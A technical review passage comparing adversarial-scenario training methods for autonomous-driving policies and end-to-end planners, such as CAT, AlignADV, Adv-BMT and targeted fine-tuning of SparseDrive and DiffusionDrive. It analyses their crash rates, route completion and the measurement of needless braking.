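Mei and colleagues trained policies for up to a million steps on 382 scenes and tested them on 98 others, both as recorded and with an attacker added. The step counts in the table are how many training steps a policy needed to bring its crash rate in ordinary scenes below 16%.

| Generator and sampling | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Crash rate, attacked | Steps needed |
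|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay, random | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | Not reached |
| CAT, random | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Solvable, random | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Solvable, fixed difficulty scores | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 876,497 |
| Solvable, past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 913,249 |
| Solvable, predicted failure | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

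The full method cut the crash rate in ordinary scenes from 15.95% to 11.80%, a relative reduction of 26%, and cut it by about 12% in attacked scenes. It reached a 16% crash rate in 40.6% fewer steps than CAT.

The solvable generator accounts for two-thirds of the saved steps but only 1.2 of the 4.2 percentage points by which the crash rate fell. That is about one test scene in 98, and it is within the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 1.3 points for CAT and 2.6 for the solvable generator. Choosing scenes by predicted failure accounts for the other 3 points. No policy trained with both this sampler and CAT's original generator, so the table can't show whether the sampler would have worked on its own. The calculation above suggests it might have done worse with CAT's generator.

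The saving in steps is also sensitive to how progress is measured. CAT finished at 15.95%, barely under the 16% mark, so it was bound to reach that mark late. A mark of 17% might have shown a much smaller saving. When Mei and colleagues measured progress in attacked scenes instead, with a mark of 36%, the solvable generator alone saved only 5.8% of the steps, and the full method saved 30.9%.

### How much attack, and when

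The simplest mixture keeps a fixed share of attacked scenes throughout training. The policy continues to train on ordinary driving, and because the share is known, the trainer can correct for attacks being far more common in training than on the road. The drawback is that the same share has to suit the policy both early and late in training.

Gradually raising the share of attacked scenes gives the policy time to learn basic driving first. In AlignADV, the probability of generating a new attack starts at zero, climbs steadily to 90% by halfway through training, and stays there. The remaining 10% of runs come from a library that can hold five earlier attacks for every recorded scene. If the library is full and every scene has the same weight, fewer than 2% of runs in the second half of training use an unaltered recording. Despite this, the policy had the lowest crash rate in ordinary scenes.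 This may be because an attack changes the path of only one car, so most of the traffic in an attacked scene is still ordinary.

A trainer can also store ordinary and attacked driving in separate memories. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms save past experience and learn from small random batches of it, so if attacks are rare, the batches contain few of them. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps two memories and draws half of every batch from each. Its adversary slightly alters the positions and speeds that the policy receives, rather than driving a car, and does so at no more than five moments in a run of up to 30 steps. If it used all five in a full run, a sixth of the experience would come from attacks, or about 11 examples in a batch of 64. Separate memories raise that to 32 without making attacks more frequent while the policy drives.

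The policy had to turn left across traffic at a simulated junction, controlling only its acceleration. It never crashed without attacks. It crashed in 3.67% of runs under the weakest attacks, compared with 31.83% for the best of the other methods, but its crash rate rose to 38.67% under the strongest. Part of the gain came from driving more slowly. The policy averaged 10.98 metres per second without attacks, while a policy from ordinary PPO training averaged 12.97 and didn't crash either. The method also penalises the policy for reacting differently to the true and the altered input, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate memories.

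The most ambitious option is to search for the best mixture of training scenes. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten mixtures over 12 rounds. In each round, a separate policy trains on each mixture for 25,000 steps and then takes a driving test. The program keeps the best mixtures, then combines and alters them to produce new ones. Each new mixture also starts with an already trained policy, so skills carry over between rounds. The scenes come from 400 Waymo recordings, 1,510 generated variations and 658 attacks produced by CAT.

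Ye and colleagues then averaged the winning mixtures into a fixed schedule:

| Training steps | Typical traffic |
|---|---|
| 0–25,000 | Dense, with short gaps |
| 25,000–75,000 | Smooth and well spaced |
| 75,000–150,000 | Fast, dense and changeable |
| 150,000–250,000 | Sparse, on roads with more complex edges |
| 250,000–275,000 | Slow, with wide safety margins |
| 275,000–300,000 | Calm and steady |

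The schedule ends with calm driving, rather than going from easy to hard or becoming steadily more dangerous. AlignADV's ends with 90% new attacks. Both studies used MetaDrive, Waymo scenes and the TD3 algorithm, but neither tested the other's schedule, so how training should end remains an open question.

Over five training runs per method, policies trained on this schedule averaged 82.7 out of 100 on an overall driving score. CAT reached 80.1, an easy-to-hard curriculum 79.8 and log replay 78.6. On Waymo test scenes, the crash rate was 13.2% with the schedule and 16.2% with CAT. On nuScenes test scenes, CAT's crash rate was slightly lower, at 20.0% compared with 21.9%, and the schedule's advantage came from its policies leaving the road half as often.

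One run with the schedule takes 300,000 steps, but finding the schedule took 3 million, and the other methods had no comparable search. The search seems to have mattered, because when Ye and colleagues replaced it with random mixtures in each round, the best score was 71.8, well below that of plain log replay. This was a single run, but it suggests that variety alone isn't enough.

### Warning signs during training

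Falling route completion is one warning sign of needless caution, which crash rate alone doesn't reveal. In Mei's experiment, sampling by fixed difficulty scores gave almost the same crash rate in ordinary scenes as random sampling (14.70% compared with 14.79%), but route completion was more than three points lower.

In the extreme case, an overcautious policy stands still, so the trainer can monitor average speed and time spent stationary in unattacked scenes. A policy can also be overcautious without stopping completely, as Kuutti's car-following policy was when it stayed far behind the car in front. If the policy becomes overcautious, the trainer can check how many recent attacks were solvable before changing the reward.

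A policy can also forget ordinary driving. A neural network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned, so training on new situations can overwrite its responses to old ones. Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which training fixes one weakness and another appears. To detect forgetting, a trainer needs to test the policy regularly on a fixed set of ordinary scenes that are never used in training. In Wei's comparison, a policy trained under continuous attack crashed in 18.33% of test runs without attacks. Forgetting may not be the cause, since a policy trained without attacks, using another standard algorithm called SAC, crashed in 10.83% of the same test runs, and results varied widely between training runs.

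The attacker can fail too, by settling on a single attack. The crash rate under attack then falls quickly, but the policy has learned to counter only that attack. A sudden improvement is therefore a reason to test the policy against a newly trained attacker. Measuring how much the attacks differ also helps. Mei and colleagues measured the spread of all the candidate paths, but the policy faces only the path that the scoring selects, so a generator can propose 32 different paths in every scene and still deliver the same cut-in each time.

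## A worked case: fine-tuning two camera-based planners on 50 scenes each

In a simulator such as MetaDrive, which doesn't use realistic images, creating a new attack requires little beyond the search that finds it. Training a camera-based planner also requires realistic video of the attack from every camera. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) made such videos for two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Fine-tuning each planner on 50 scenes roughly halved its crash rate in NeuroNCAP.

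Both planners learned by imitation, and both compare several paths before choosing one. SparseDrive works from 18 typical paths, six for each command (left, right or straight). According to *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), DiffusionDrive adds a little random noise to each of its typical paths and then removes it over a few steps, which adapts the path to the scene. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned the published versions of both, continuing the training from where it had stopped.

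### Locating the fault

Before generating anything, the team checked whether the planners crashed because they had failed to detect the other vehicle. For each NeuroNCAP run, they counted the vehicle as detected if the planner's detections included it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 metres away. The DiffusionDrive runs divided as follows:

| Other vehicle | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
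|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Crossing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive crashed in 29.0% of runs, and it had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of those crashes (27.8% of all runs). For SparseDrive the share was 95.8%. The limit of 0.5 is arbitrary, so the team varied it from 0.3 to 0.7. DiffusionDrive's share fell from 97.8% to 89.3% and SparseDrive's from 97.0% to 92.5%, so the conclusion holds.

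The 95.9% is close to DiffusionDrive's detection rate across all runs, 93%, so it is weaker evidence than the last row of the table. Perfect detection could have prevented crashes in at most 1.2% of runs, and another 27.8% would still have crashed. Ljungbergh and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when they applied a crude braking rule to UniAD's detections. The rule braked for anything less than two seconds ahead. With stationary vehicles, it crashed in 9.6% of runs, compared with 87.8% for UniAD's own uncorrected plan.

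Some of what Seyam and colleagues call planning failures may, however, be forecasting failures, because a model can detect a vehicle without correctly predicting where it will go. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 80.4% of SparseDrive's collisions in ordinary nuScenes driving involved a detected object and 13.0% an undetected one. They note that the detected cases include failures to forecast motion as well as failures to plan. In Ljungbergh's tests, UniAD located crossing vehicles 5 to 15 metres away 92% of the time, but predicted their position three seconds ahead only 72% of the time.

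Because of this diagnosis, the team froze the perception layers and retrained only layers in the planning head, the part of the network that turns perception features into a path.

### Attacking a copy of the planning head

The team wanted to use gradients to find attacks, as KING does, but also to include the planner's reaction in the calculation. For a camera-based planner, this requires calculating how a small change in the attacker's steering alters every image, and how those altered images change the planned path.

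The renderer is too slow for this. The team used the video generator from *MagicDrive-V2* (2024), which draws street scenes from a layout of roads and boxes. Generating a 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). The search makes up to 60 attempts per scene, with 40 small adjustments in each. At one clip per adjustment, a single scene would need up to 3,360 GPU-hours, not counting the time needed to compute the gradient.

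The team therefore searched against a surrogate, a stand-in for the planner that needs no images:

π̂(b) = H(A(b)).

Here b is the true state of the scene, consisting of the boxes around other road users with their recent motion, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the command. H is a copy of the planner's planning head with its weights fixed. A is a small adapter network that converts b into features like those H normally receives from the cameras. It has 0.83 million parameters, while SparseDrive has 86.2 million.

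To train the adapter, the team ran the real planner on nuScenes and recorded the features c that its perception layers produced and the path τ that it chose. Training then minimised

‖A(b) − c‖² + 0.1 × ‖π̂(b) − τ‖².

The first term makes the adapter's features resemble the real ones, and the second makes the resulting path resemble the real path. The surrogate always receives the true vehicle positions, so the diagnosis had to come first. If the planners had crashed mainly because they missed vehicles, the surrogate would not have shared that weakness.

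On nuScenes recordings that the adapter had not trained on, the surrogate's path differed from SparseDrive's by 0.62 metres on average, about as much as SparseDrive's differed from the human driver's. Collisions are harder to predict. When the surrogate predicted one, SparseDrive also collided in 60% of cases and DiffusionDrive in 67%, although collisions occurred in only about 1.5% of samples. But the surrogate predicted only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's. These percentages are based on roughly 80 and 70 collisions in ordinary driving, so they are weak evidence of how well the surrogate predicts behaviour under attack.

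Before fine-tuning, SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of its 50 finished scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 26 of its 50. So many attacks that worked on the surrogate failed on the real planners. The team kept the scenes with failed attacks because each still included an example of a safe response.

### Making the attacks differ

Each attack is a list of accelerations and steering angles for one car, and a bicycle model turns this list into a path. The search adjusts the list to bring the car towards the surrogate's planned path and make both vehicles reach the meeting point at the same time. Other terms in the search objective keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits of steering, acceleration and jerk. The surrogate replans at several moments along the way, so the search accounts for how the planner would react.

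A search of this kind tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. To counter this, the team used MAP-Elites, a method from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that divides the possible solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their five-by-five grid had the angle of approach on one axis and the time gap at the meeting point on the other. Suppose the search finds a cut-in that passes 0.5 metres from the ego vehicle and a head-on approach that passes at 0.8 metres. An ordinary search would keep only the cut-in, but MAP-Elites keeps both because they fall into different cells.

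The team left much of this variety out of the training data. From each grid of up to 25 attacks, it kept only the one that came closest to the ego vehicle. The final 50 differ because they come from different streets and different grid cells. The attacks on SparseDrive included cut-ins, head-on approaches and cars that braked in front of it, while those on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches. Seyam and colleagues interpret this as a weakness specific to DiffusionDrive. But DiffusionDrive crashed in 57% of its runs with oncoming vehicles, so the search seems to have missed one of its worst weaknesses. The team did not train on attacks found without the grid, so the grid's contribution is unknown.

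### Solving for the escape

A training scene also needs a label, the path that the ego vehicle should have taken. The team held the attacker's path fixed and ran a second MAP-Elites search over possible escapes. One axis of the grid went from braking to accelerating and the other from left to right. An escape had to stay on the road, avoid everyone else, respect the car's physical limits and still lead towards the destination. The label was the valid escape that passed farthest from the attacker.

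If no path stayed 4 metres clear of the attacker after a reaction delay of one second, the team discarded the scene as unavoidable. This removed 15% of attacks, so the team needed about 59 attacks to get 50 usable scenes. Unlike Mei's rule-based expert, the solver can swerve and allows for a reaction delay, but both have access to the attacker's whole future path. The 4-metre threshold also excludes some avoidable crashes, such as those where a driver could get past with at most 2 metres to spare.

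To isolate the effect of the label, the team fine-tuned DiffusionDrive three times on the same scripted scenes, changing only the response it had to copy. It crashed in 30.8% of runs when trained on the solved escapes, 33.1% when the label was always to brake as hard as possible, and 34.3% when trained on paths from a learned expert, a generative model trained on human driving. All three rates were lower than the original model's 37.5%.

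The margin over plain braking is only 2.3 percentage points, about as much as results vary between training runs elsewhere in the study. Seyam and colleagues suggest that braking does so well because there is one attacker and no cross traffic, so stopping usually works. Stopping cannot work against NeuroNCAP's oncoming vehicles, which hit a stopped car too. Those runs require steering, so the solver should have an advantage there.

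### Fine-tuning and the results

The team mixed the 50 rendered scenes with ordinary nuScenes recordings and repeated each scene eight times, which raised their share of the training samples from about 2% to 13.6%. Training ran for 30 passes, so the planner was trained on each attack 240 times.

Three other sets of 50 scenes, with the same renderer and the same training recipe, served as baselines:

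- Recovery scenes contain no attacker. They move the ego vehicle off its path and pair it with a human-driven path that leads back, much as ChauffeurNet did. The model for them was *SimScale* (2025), a project that used 147,000 simulated scenes, so 50 is a weak test of the idea.
- Scripted scenes place a stationary or oncoming vehicle on the ego vehicle's route, with labels from the learned expert.
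- Near-miss scenes follow Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*. Their attacker passes close to the ego vehicle's recorded path without touching it, and the recorded path is the label, so the example to copy is a driver who doesn't react.

The table gives NeuroNCAP crash rates, averaged over three training runs with their standard deviations.

| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
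|---|---|---|
| None (published planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 34.7% ± 3.7 |
| Scripted | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 34.3% ± 1.5 |
| Near-miss | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 4.5 |
| Aimed at this planner | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 19.2% ± 4.6 |

DiffusionDrive did far better after fine-tuning on the targeted scenes than on any other set, with a 15-point lead over the scripted scenes. Scripted scenes with solved escapes reached 30.8%, so the better label accounts for 3.5 points of that lead and the attacks for the other 11.6. When the team swapped the two planners' targeted scenes, each planner again did best on its own set.

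SparseDrive's results are harder to interpret because every set of scenes helped it. Even the near-miss scenes, whose labels show no reaction, cut its crash rate by almost 9 points, so some of the improvement may come from further training itself. Fine-tuning SparseDrive for just as long on nuScenes alone would have settled this, but the study has no such control. The safest estimate of what targeting added for SparseDrive is the 5.7-point difference between the targeted and scripted scenes, and an unknown part of that is due to the label.

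A planner could also have learned to take evasive action whenever the images looked artificial, because the ordinary recordings in the mixture were real images and the attacks were rendered. That shortcut would help on NeuroNCAP, where all the images are artificial, but it can't explain most of the gain. NeuroNCAP uses a different kind of renderer, and the scripted scenes would have offered the same shortcut but barely helped DiffusionDrive. In *RiskStage*, a similar project, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the shortcut by rendering the ordinary scenes as well. They also tried several mixtures, and their three planners drove best in closed loop when 25% or 50% of the scenes contained an attack. Seyam and colleagues report only one mixture, which may contain too few attacks.

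The gains varied by type of threat. On NeuroNCAP's five-point scale, SparseDrive's score with crossing vehicles rose from 3.40 to 4.91 and DiffusionDrive's from 2.85 to 4.35. With stationary vehicles, SparseDrive reached the full 5 points. Oncoming vehicles remained the hardest. SparseDrive scored 4.01 with them after targeted training, lower than after training on scripted scenes (4.13) or near-miss scenes (4.28). The overall crash rate is the average of the rates for the three types, and a crash lowers the score by 1 to 5 points, so SparseDrive's crash rate with oncoming vehicles after targeted training must be between 27% and 35%.

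### A similar project with a different starting point

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) also froze perception and fine-tuned two planners on generated attacks with computed escapes. Its 100 scenes were not aimed at either planner. SparseDrive's crash rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The team had given SparseDrive nine extra evasive paths, which may have made the new behaviour easier to learn. Without fine-tuning, the extra paths raised its crash rate to 57.0%. The 28.2% is probably slightly too low, because the team chose the training stage with the best closed-loop performance.

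After fine-tuning, their SparseDrive was thus at about the level where Seyam's started. *ImagiDrive* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same planner at 93.9% before any fine-tuning. The three studies' results for the same published planner on the same test differ by a factor of more than three, probably because each team ran it differently. Even small differences can matter a lot. For example, UniAD has a final step that pushes its planned path away from predicted obstacles, and Ljungbergh and colleagues measured a crash rate of 68.7% with that step and 88.6% without it. This problem does not affect Seyam's halving, which compares results within one set-up, but the 12.2% should not be compared with figures from other papers.

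### Ordinary driving

On ordinary nuScenes recordings, the planners' collision rates changed little after targeted training, from 0.094% to 0.088% for SparseDrive and from 0.079% to 0.071% for DiffusionDrive. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres for SparseDrive and hardly changed for DiffusionDrive.

These are open-loop comparisons, which *SparseDrive* (2024) lists as an incomplete measure of performance. Collisions are also so rare in this data that a few samples determine the collision rate. More importantly, neither test would show whether a planner is needlessly cautious. Every NeuroNCAP run contains a threat, so a planner isn't penalized for braking or swerving too readily, and the study has no closed-loop test in traffic without an attacker.

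### What it cost and what it left out

The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering about 70, not counting training the adapter and the planner. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search without gradients, using the real planner and one rendered clip per candidate, would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours. That estimate depends on their slow renderer. Theocharous and colleagues spend about an hour reconstructing a street, and then each new scene takes about two and a half minutes to render and clean up. At that speed, 60 candidates for each of 50 streets would take roughly 180 hours. Searching against the real planner may soon be practical, although without gradients it would probably find weaker attacks.

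Each training scene has a single attacker and no pedestrians or cyclists. NeuroNCAP, the only closed-loop simulator in the study, is similarly sparse. It removes all other moving vehicles, so a planner that swerves into the next lane meets no moving traffic there. Its attacker follows a fixed path whatever the planner does, and its renderer cannot draw pedestrians because their bodies change shape as they move. All its scenarios are built from 14 nuScenes recordings.

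The surrogate also limits which failures the search can find. It missed nearly half of the planners' real collisions in ordinary driving, and the search can't exploit a weakness that the surrogate doesn't share. The search can't find any failure that begins in the camera images, such as not seeing a lorry that blends into a bright sky, because the surrogate always receives the lorry's true position.

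## Measuring the gain over clean training

Part of SparseDrive's improvement after fine-tuning may have come simply from further training. To measure the effect of the injected obstacles, a researcher has to compare two policies whose training differed only in whether it included them.

### What has to stay the same

Both policies should have the same architecture and the same number of training steps and scenes. The number of scenes is easy to overlook. A trainer who adds an attacked version of each of 500 recorded scenes ends up with 1,000 scenes, and a policy trained on 1,000 ordinary scenes might have improved as well.

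Training also involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes a network's random starting weights and the order of its training scenes, and two seeds can produce policies with noticeably different crash rates. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several seeds and average the results. Suppose crash rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and R policies all drive the same m test scenes. If p is their average crash rate, its standard error is at most about

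√( s²/R + p(1 − p)/m ).

With a crash rate of 20%, a spread of 2 points between seeds, 5 seeds and 100 scenes, the standard error of the crash rate is 4.1 points. Using 50 seeds on the same 100 scenes lowers it only to 4.0, while using 1,600 scenes with the same 5 seeds lowers it to 1.3.

Researchers can measure the gain more precisely by running both policies on the same test scenes and comparing them scene by scene. Suppose one policy crashes in 20 of 100 scenes and the other in 13. If they crash in unrelated scenes, the difference of 7 points has a standard error of about 5. If the better policy avoids crashing in 8 of the scenes where the other crashes, and crashes in only one scene where the other doesn't, the standard error is about 3. Most papers publish only the averages, so readers can't make this calculation.

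The test should include attacked scenes, to check whether the policy learned what the training was for, and ordinary scenes, to check whether the training made it drive worse elsewhere. Jin's phantom training, for example, would have looked like a pure gain if every test scene had contained a phantom.

### How to count needless braking

Measuring both crash rate and route completion detects a policy that stops before its destination, but not one that completes the route while braking hard for obstacles that aren't there.

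The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, includes a test for unnecessary automatic braking (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). A car fails if its automatic braking slows it by at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) more than the driver's own braking would. Testers check this in two situations, with and without the driver braking, in daylight at 80 kilometres per hour. In one, the car approaches a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two stationary cars.

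Both situations use real but harmless objects, so a car could pass the test and still brake for a shadow. The measured part of each run begins five seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, or about 111 metres away, which is far too little driving to show how often a car brakes unnecessarily. The limit would also miss some of the braking that Tesla drivers complained about, since slowing by 10 miles per hour over three seconds averages only 0.15 g.

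These tests do not become compulsory for most manufacturers until 1 September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying that date to 1 September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explains that current systems do not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

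A training study could use the 0.25 g limit and count how often a policy brakes that much harder than the human driver did in the same recorded scene. This count would require far more driving than crash tests usually include. A hundred nine-second scenes add up to 15 minutes, and a policy that brakes needlessly once an hour on average would have a 78% chance of never doing so in that time. Neither CAT's results nor Adv-BMT's main results, both discussed below, include a count of needless braking.

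### CAT's four training regimes

Zhang and colleagues trained four sets of policies on the same 400 Waymo scenes, using the same algorithm, and tested them on 100 others. The policies received their own speed and heading, directions to the next points on the route, and 72 simulated laser readings with a range of 50 metres. One set trained on log replay alone, and the other three trained on scripted attacks, precomputed attacks and CAT's attacks respectively.

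| Training | Route completion, ordinary | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completion, attacked | Crash rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 72.91% | 19.89% | 63.48% | 43.33% |
| Scripted attacks | 62.42% | 15.61% | 56.68% | 30.31% |
| Precomputed attacks | 68.89% | 17.15% | 63.48% | 36.96% |
| CAT | 72.47% | 13.43% | 67.62% | 28.15% |

In ordinary scenes, CAT cut the crash rate by 6.46 percentage points compared with log replay, a relative cut of 32%. In attacked scenes, it cut the rate by 15.18 points, or 35%. The paper writes both differences with a percent sign, so a reader could easily mistake the 6.46 for a relative cut and think the effect was much smaller.

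Training on scripted attacks also reduced crashes in ordinary scenes by 22%, but those policies covered much less of their routes. Dividing the crash rate by route completion gives a rough number of crashes per 100 full routes: 27.3 after log replay, 25.0 after scripted attacks and 18.5 after CAT. By this measure, scripted attacks cut crashes by only 8%, while CAT still cuts them by 32%.

Even CAT may have reduced progress slightly. If a crash ends the run, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their derivation, a policy that crashes less should complete more of its routes. If each crash cuts off half a route on average, 6.46 fewer crashes per 100 runs should add about 3 points to route completion, but route completion fell by 0.4 points. The policies may have driven more slowly or left the road more often. The result could also be due to chance, since the reported spread in route completion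 is about 2 points for each method.

The size of the test set matters more. For a single run on 100 scenes, a crash rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 5 points. On that basis, the 6.46-point gain in ordinary scenes is weak evidence by itself, and the 15.18-point gain in attacked scenes is much stronger. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because the figures must be averages over several runs. A single run of 100 scenes can't produce a rate of 19.89%. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds or explain what its ± values mean.

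The attacked scenes favour CAT because CAT's own generator produced them, and only the CAT-trained policies had trained against it. The generator based its attacks on each policy's driving, so the four sets of policies also faced different attacks. Some of the remaining 28% of crashes may have been unavoidable, since the generator doesn't check whether the car could escape.

The table lists the same route completion in attacked scenes, 63.48% with a spread of 1.46 points, for training on log replay and training on precomputed attacks. This is more likely a copying error than a coincidence. If the log-replay figure is the wrong one, the size of CAT's apparent 4-point gain in route completion under attack is unknown. The crash rates differ between the two rows, so any error probably doesn't affect them.

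The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain came from the attacks or only from more varied training. The log-replay policies trained on 400 fixed scenes, while CAT kept producing new versions of those scenes. A better control would give the other car a randomly chosen plausible path each time. ADV-0's highest temperature comes closest to this, and it gave worse results than a moderate one.

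### Adversarial data or just more data

Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, compared adversarial data with more data of other kinds. They used three simulated tasks, none of them road driving: a robot crossing a flat area with obstacles, a robot arm reaching for a ball between boxes, and an aircraft following the centre line of a runway. In each task, a network turned an image into waypoints and a conventional controller followed them.

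To make a scene harder, their program describes it with a list of numbers v, which an image generator can turn back into a picture. It then searches for an altered list v′ that minimises

−C(v′) + κ‖v′ − v‖².

C is the controller's cost, which rises when the robot has to swerve or strays from its waypoints. The second term keeps the new scene similar to the original, and a larger κ gives milder attacks. In the obstacle task, the search moves obstacles into the robot's intended path. A separate planner, given the position of everything in the scene, then computes a new label.

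The obstacle task has the cleanest comparison. The network trained on 7,000 original scenes, either alone or with 10,000 extra scenes of one kind. The table shows in how many of the 2,200 test scenes the robot hit something.

| Extra training scenes | Ordinary test | Larger, closer obstacles | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| Ordinary | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| Random image changes | 321 | 489 | 933 |
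| Adversarial | 334 | 422 | 623 |

In the ordinary test, adversarial scenes prevented 55 collisions and ordinary scenes prevented 75, so the extra data explains the whole improvement. In the test with larger and closer obstacles, adversarial scenes prevented 163 collisions and ordinary scenes prevented 33. About a fifth of the adversarial data's benefit there would therefore have come from any additional data, and the rest depended on the scenes being hard. The adversarial test, like CAT's, used the same generator as the training, so its larger gain is weaker evidence about other conditions.

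In the robot-arm task, the adversarial set was the smallest, with 10,000 scenes compared with 30,000 ordinary ones and 20,000 with random image changes. Even so, in tests with larger boxes, the controller's cost was 29.1% lower after adversarial training than after training with random image changes. In the aircraft task, the cost at night was 36.2% lower for a network whose original training images were all from the afternoon. But the image generator had trained on night images, so the adversarial scenes could include features of the test condition that the other sets lacked.

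### Adv-BMT's one-to-one mix

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng et al., 2025) compared several kinds of attack in driving scenes, using the same number of attacked scenes for each. Its own generator builds each attack backwards from the collision. It picks a moment on the ego vehicle's recorded path and places a new car in contact with the ego vehicle, at a random angle and speed. A network trained to predict traffic in reverse then generates a path the new car could have taken to that point. The program discards cars that hardly move or that turn too sharply.

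The team took 500 Waymo scenes and added one attacked version of each, so half the training scenes contained an attack. They trained each method for 1 million steps with eight seeds, then tested it on 100 ordinary scenes and on the same 100 scenes with an attack from Adv-BMT. SEAL, in the fourth row, generates attacks in which the attacker uses learned driving skills.

| Training scenes | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Crash rate, attacked | Route completion, attacked |
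|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary | 14% | 72% | 30% | 60% |
| Plus 500 from CAT | 14% | 71% | 29% | 62% |
| Plus 500 from STRIVE | 13% | 73% | 29% | 63% |
| Plus 500 from SEAL | 12% | 71% | 31% | 60% |
| Plus 500 from Adv-BMT | 11% | 73% | 25% | 63% |

Compared with clean training, training on Adv-BMT's attacks lowered the crash rate by 3 percentage points in ordinary scenes and by 5 in attacked ones, and route completion rose slightly in both. The clean-trained policies had only half as many training scenes, and the study has no policy trained on 1,000 ordinary scenes. However, the CAT-trained policies also had 1,000 scenes and crashed as often as the clean-trained ones in ordinary traffic, so the number of scenes alone probably doesn't explain Adv-BMT's gain. The 3-point gain is also small, amounting to three scenes in this test set.

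All of these attacks targeted the recorded drive. Liu and colleagues also ran versions of CAT and Adv-BMT that adapt to the policy during training, and the choice of generator then made little difference. The crash rate in ordinary scenes fell to 10% with CAT and 9% with Adv-BMT, and in attacked scenes it was 22% with both.

Average reward is also a poor way to compare test sets. In the study, every set of policies earned more reward in the attacked scenes than in the ordinary ones, even though the policies crashed about twice as often and completed less of the route.

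### How well CAT's gain holds up when others measure it

CAT has become a standard baseline, so later papers have repeated its comparison with clean training. All the experiments below used MetaDrive and Waymo scenes, and the crash rates are for ordinary scenes.

| Experiment | Crash rate, clean training | Crash rate, CAT | Fall in crash rate | Change in route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT (original) | 19.89% | 13.43% | 6.5 points | −0.4 points |
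| AlignADV | 18.65% | 15.95% | 2.7 points | +2.0 points |
| ADV-0 | 20.9% | 18.3% | 2.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Adv-BMT (adaptive attacks) | 14% | 10% | 4 points | +2 points |

CAT helped every time, and that consistency is stronger evidence than any single result. The original gain of 6.5 points is the largest, though, and a trainer applying CAT to new scenes of this type should probably expect 3 or 4 points. The ADV-0 row is the broadest of the four because it averages six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each.

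The gain was also smaller under attack. When CAT's generator attacked the policies in the ADV-0 experiment, the crash rate was 36.8% after clean training and 31.3% after CAT training, a fall of 5.5 points compared with 15.2 in the original.

The smaller gains have at least two possible explanations. AlignADV and ADV-0 presented rival methods, so their teams had less reason to tune CAT carefully. This may apply less to Adv-BMT, which shares two authors with CAT. Training length may also matter. The original paper lists "10E6" steps, which literally means 10 million, although 1 million may have been intended. AlignADV and Adv-BMT both stopped at 1 million.

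### Fine-tuning two path planners

Most of these policies were trained with reinforcement learning from the start. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also tests whether attacks can improve planners that have already learned from recorded driving. It uses two such planners, PlanTF, which proposes several paths and scores them, and SMART, which builds a path step by step, as a language model builds a sentence. ADV-0 fine-tuned both with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of its group.

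| Planner | Crash rate before | Crash rate after | Route completion before | Route completion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 35.7% | 26.3% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| SMART | 39.6% | 30.5% | 58.7% | 63.1% |

The crash rate fell by 26% for PlanTF and 23% for SMART. Both planners also covered more of their routes, so the drop in crashes did not come from stopping short, though the paper mentions some loss of efficiency. Both still did slightly worse than the policies trained by reinforcement learning from the start. One suggested reason is that a planner follows a path for a while before it plans again, which delays its response to a sudden attack.

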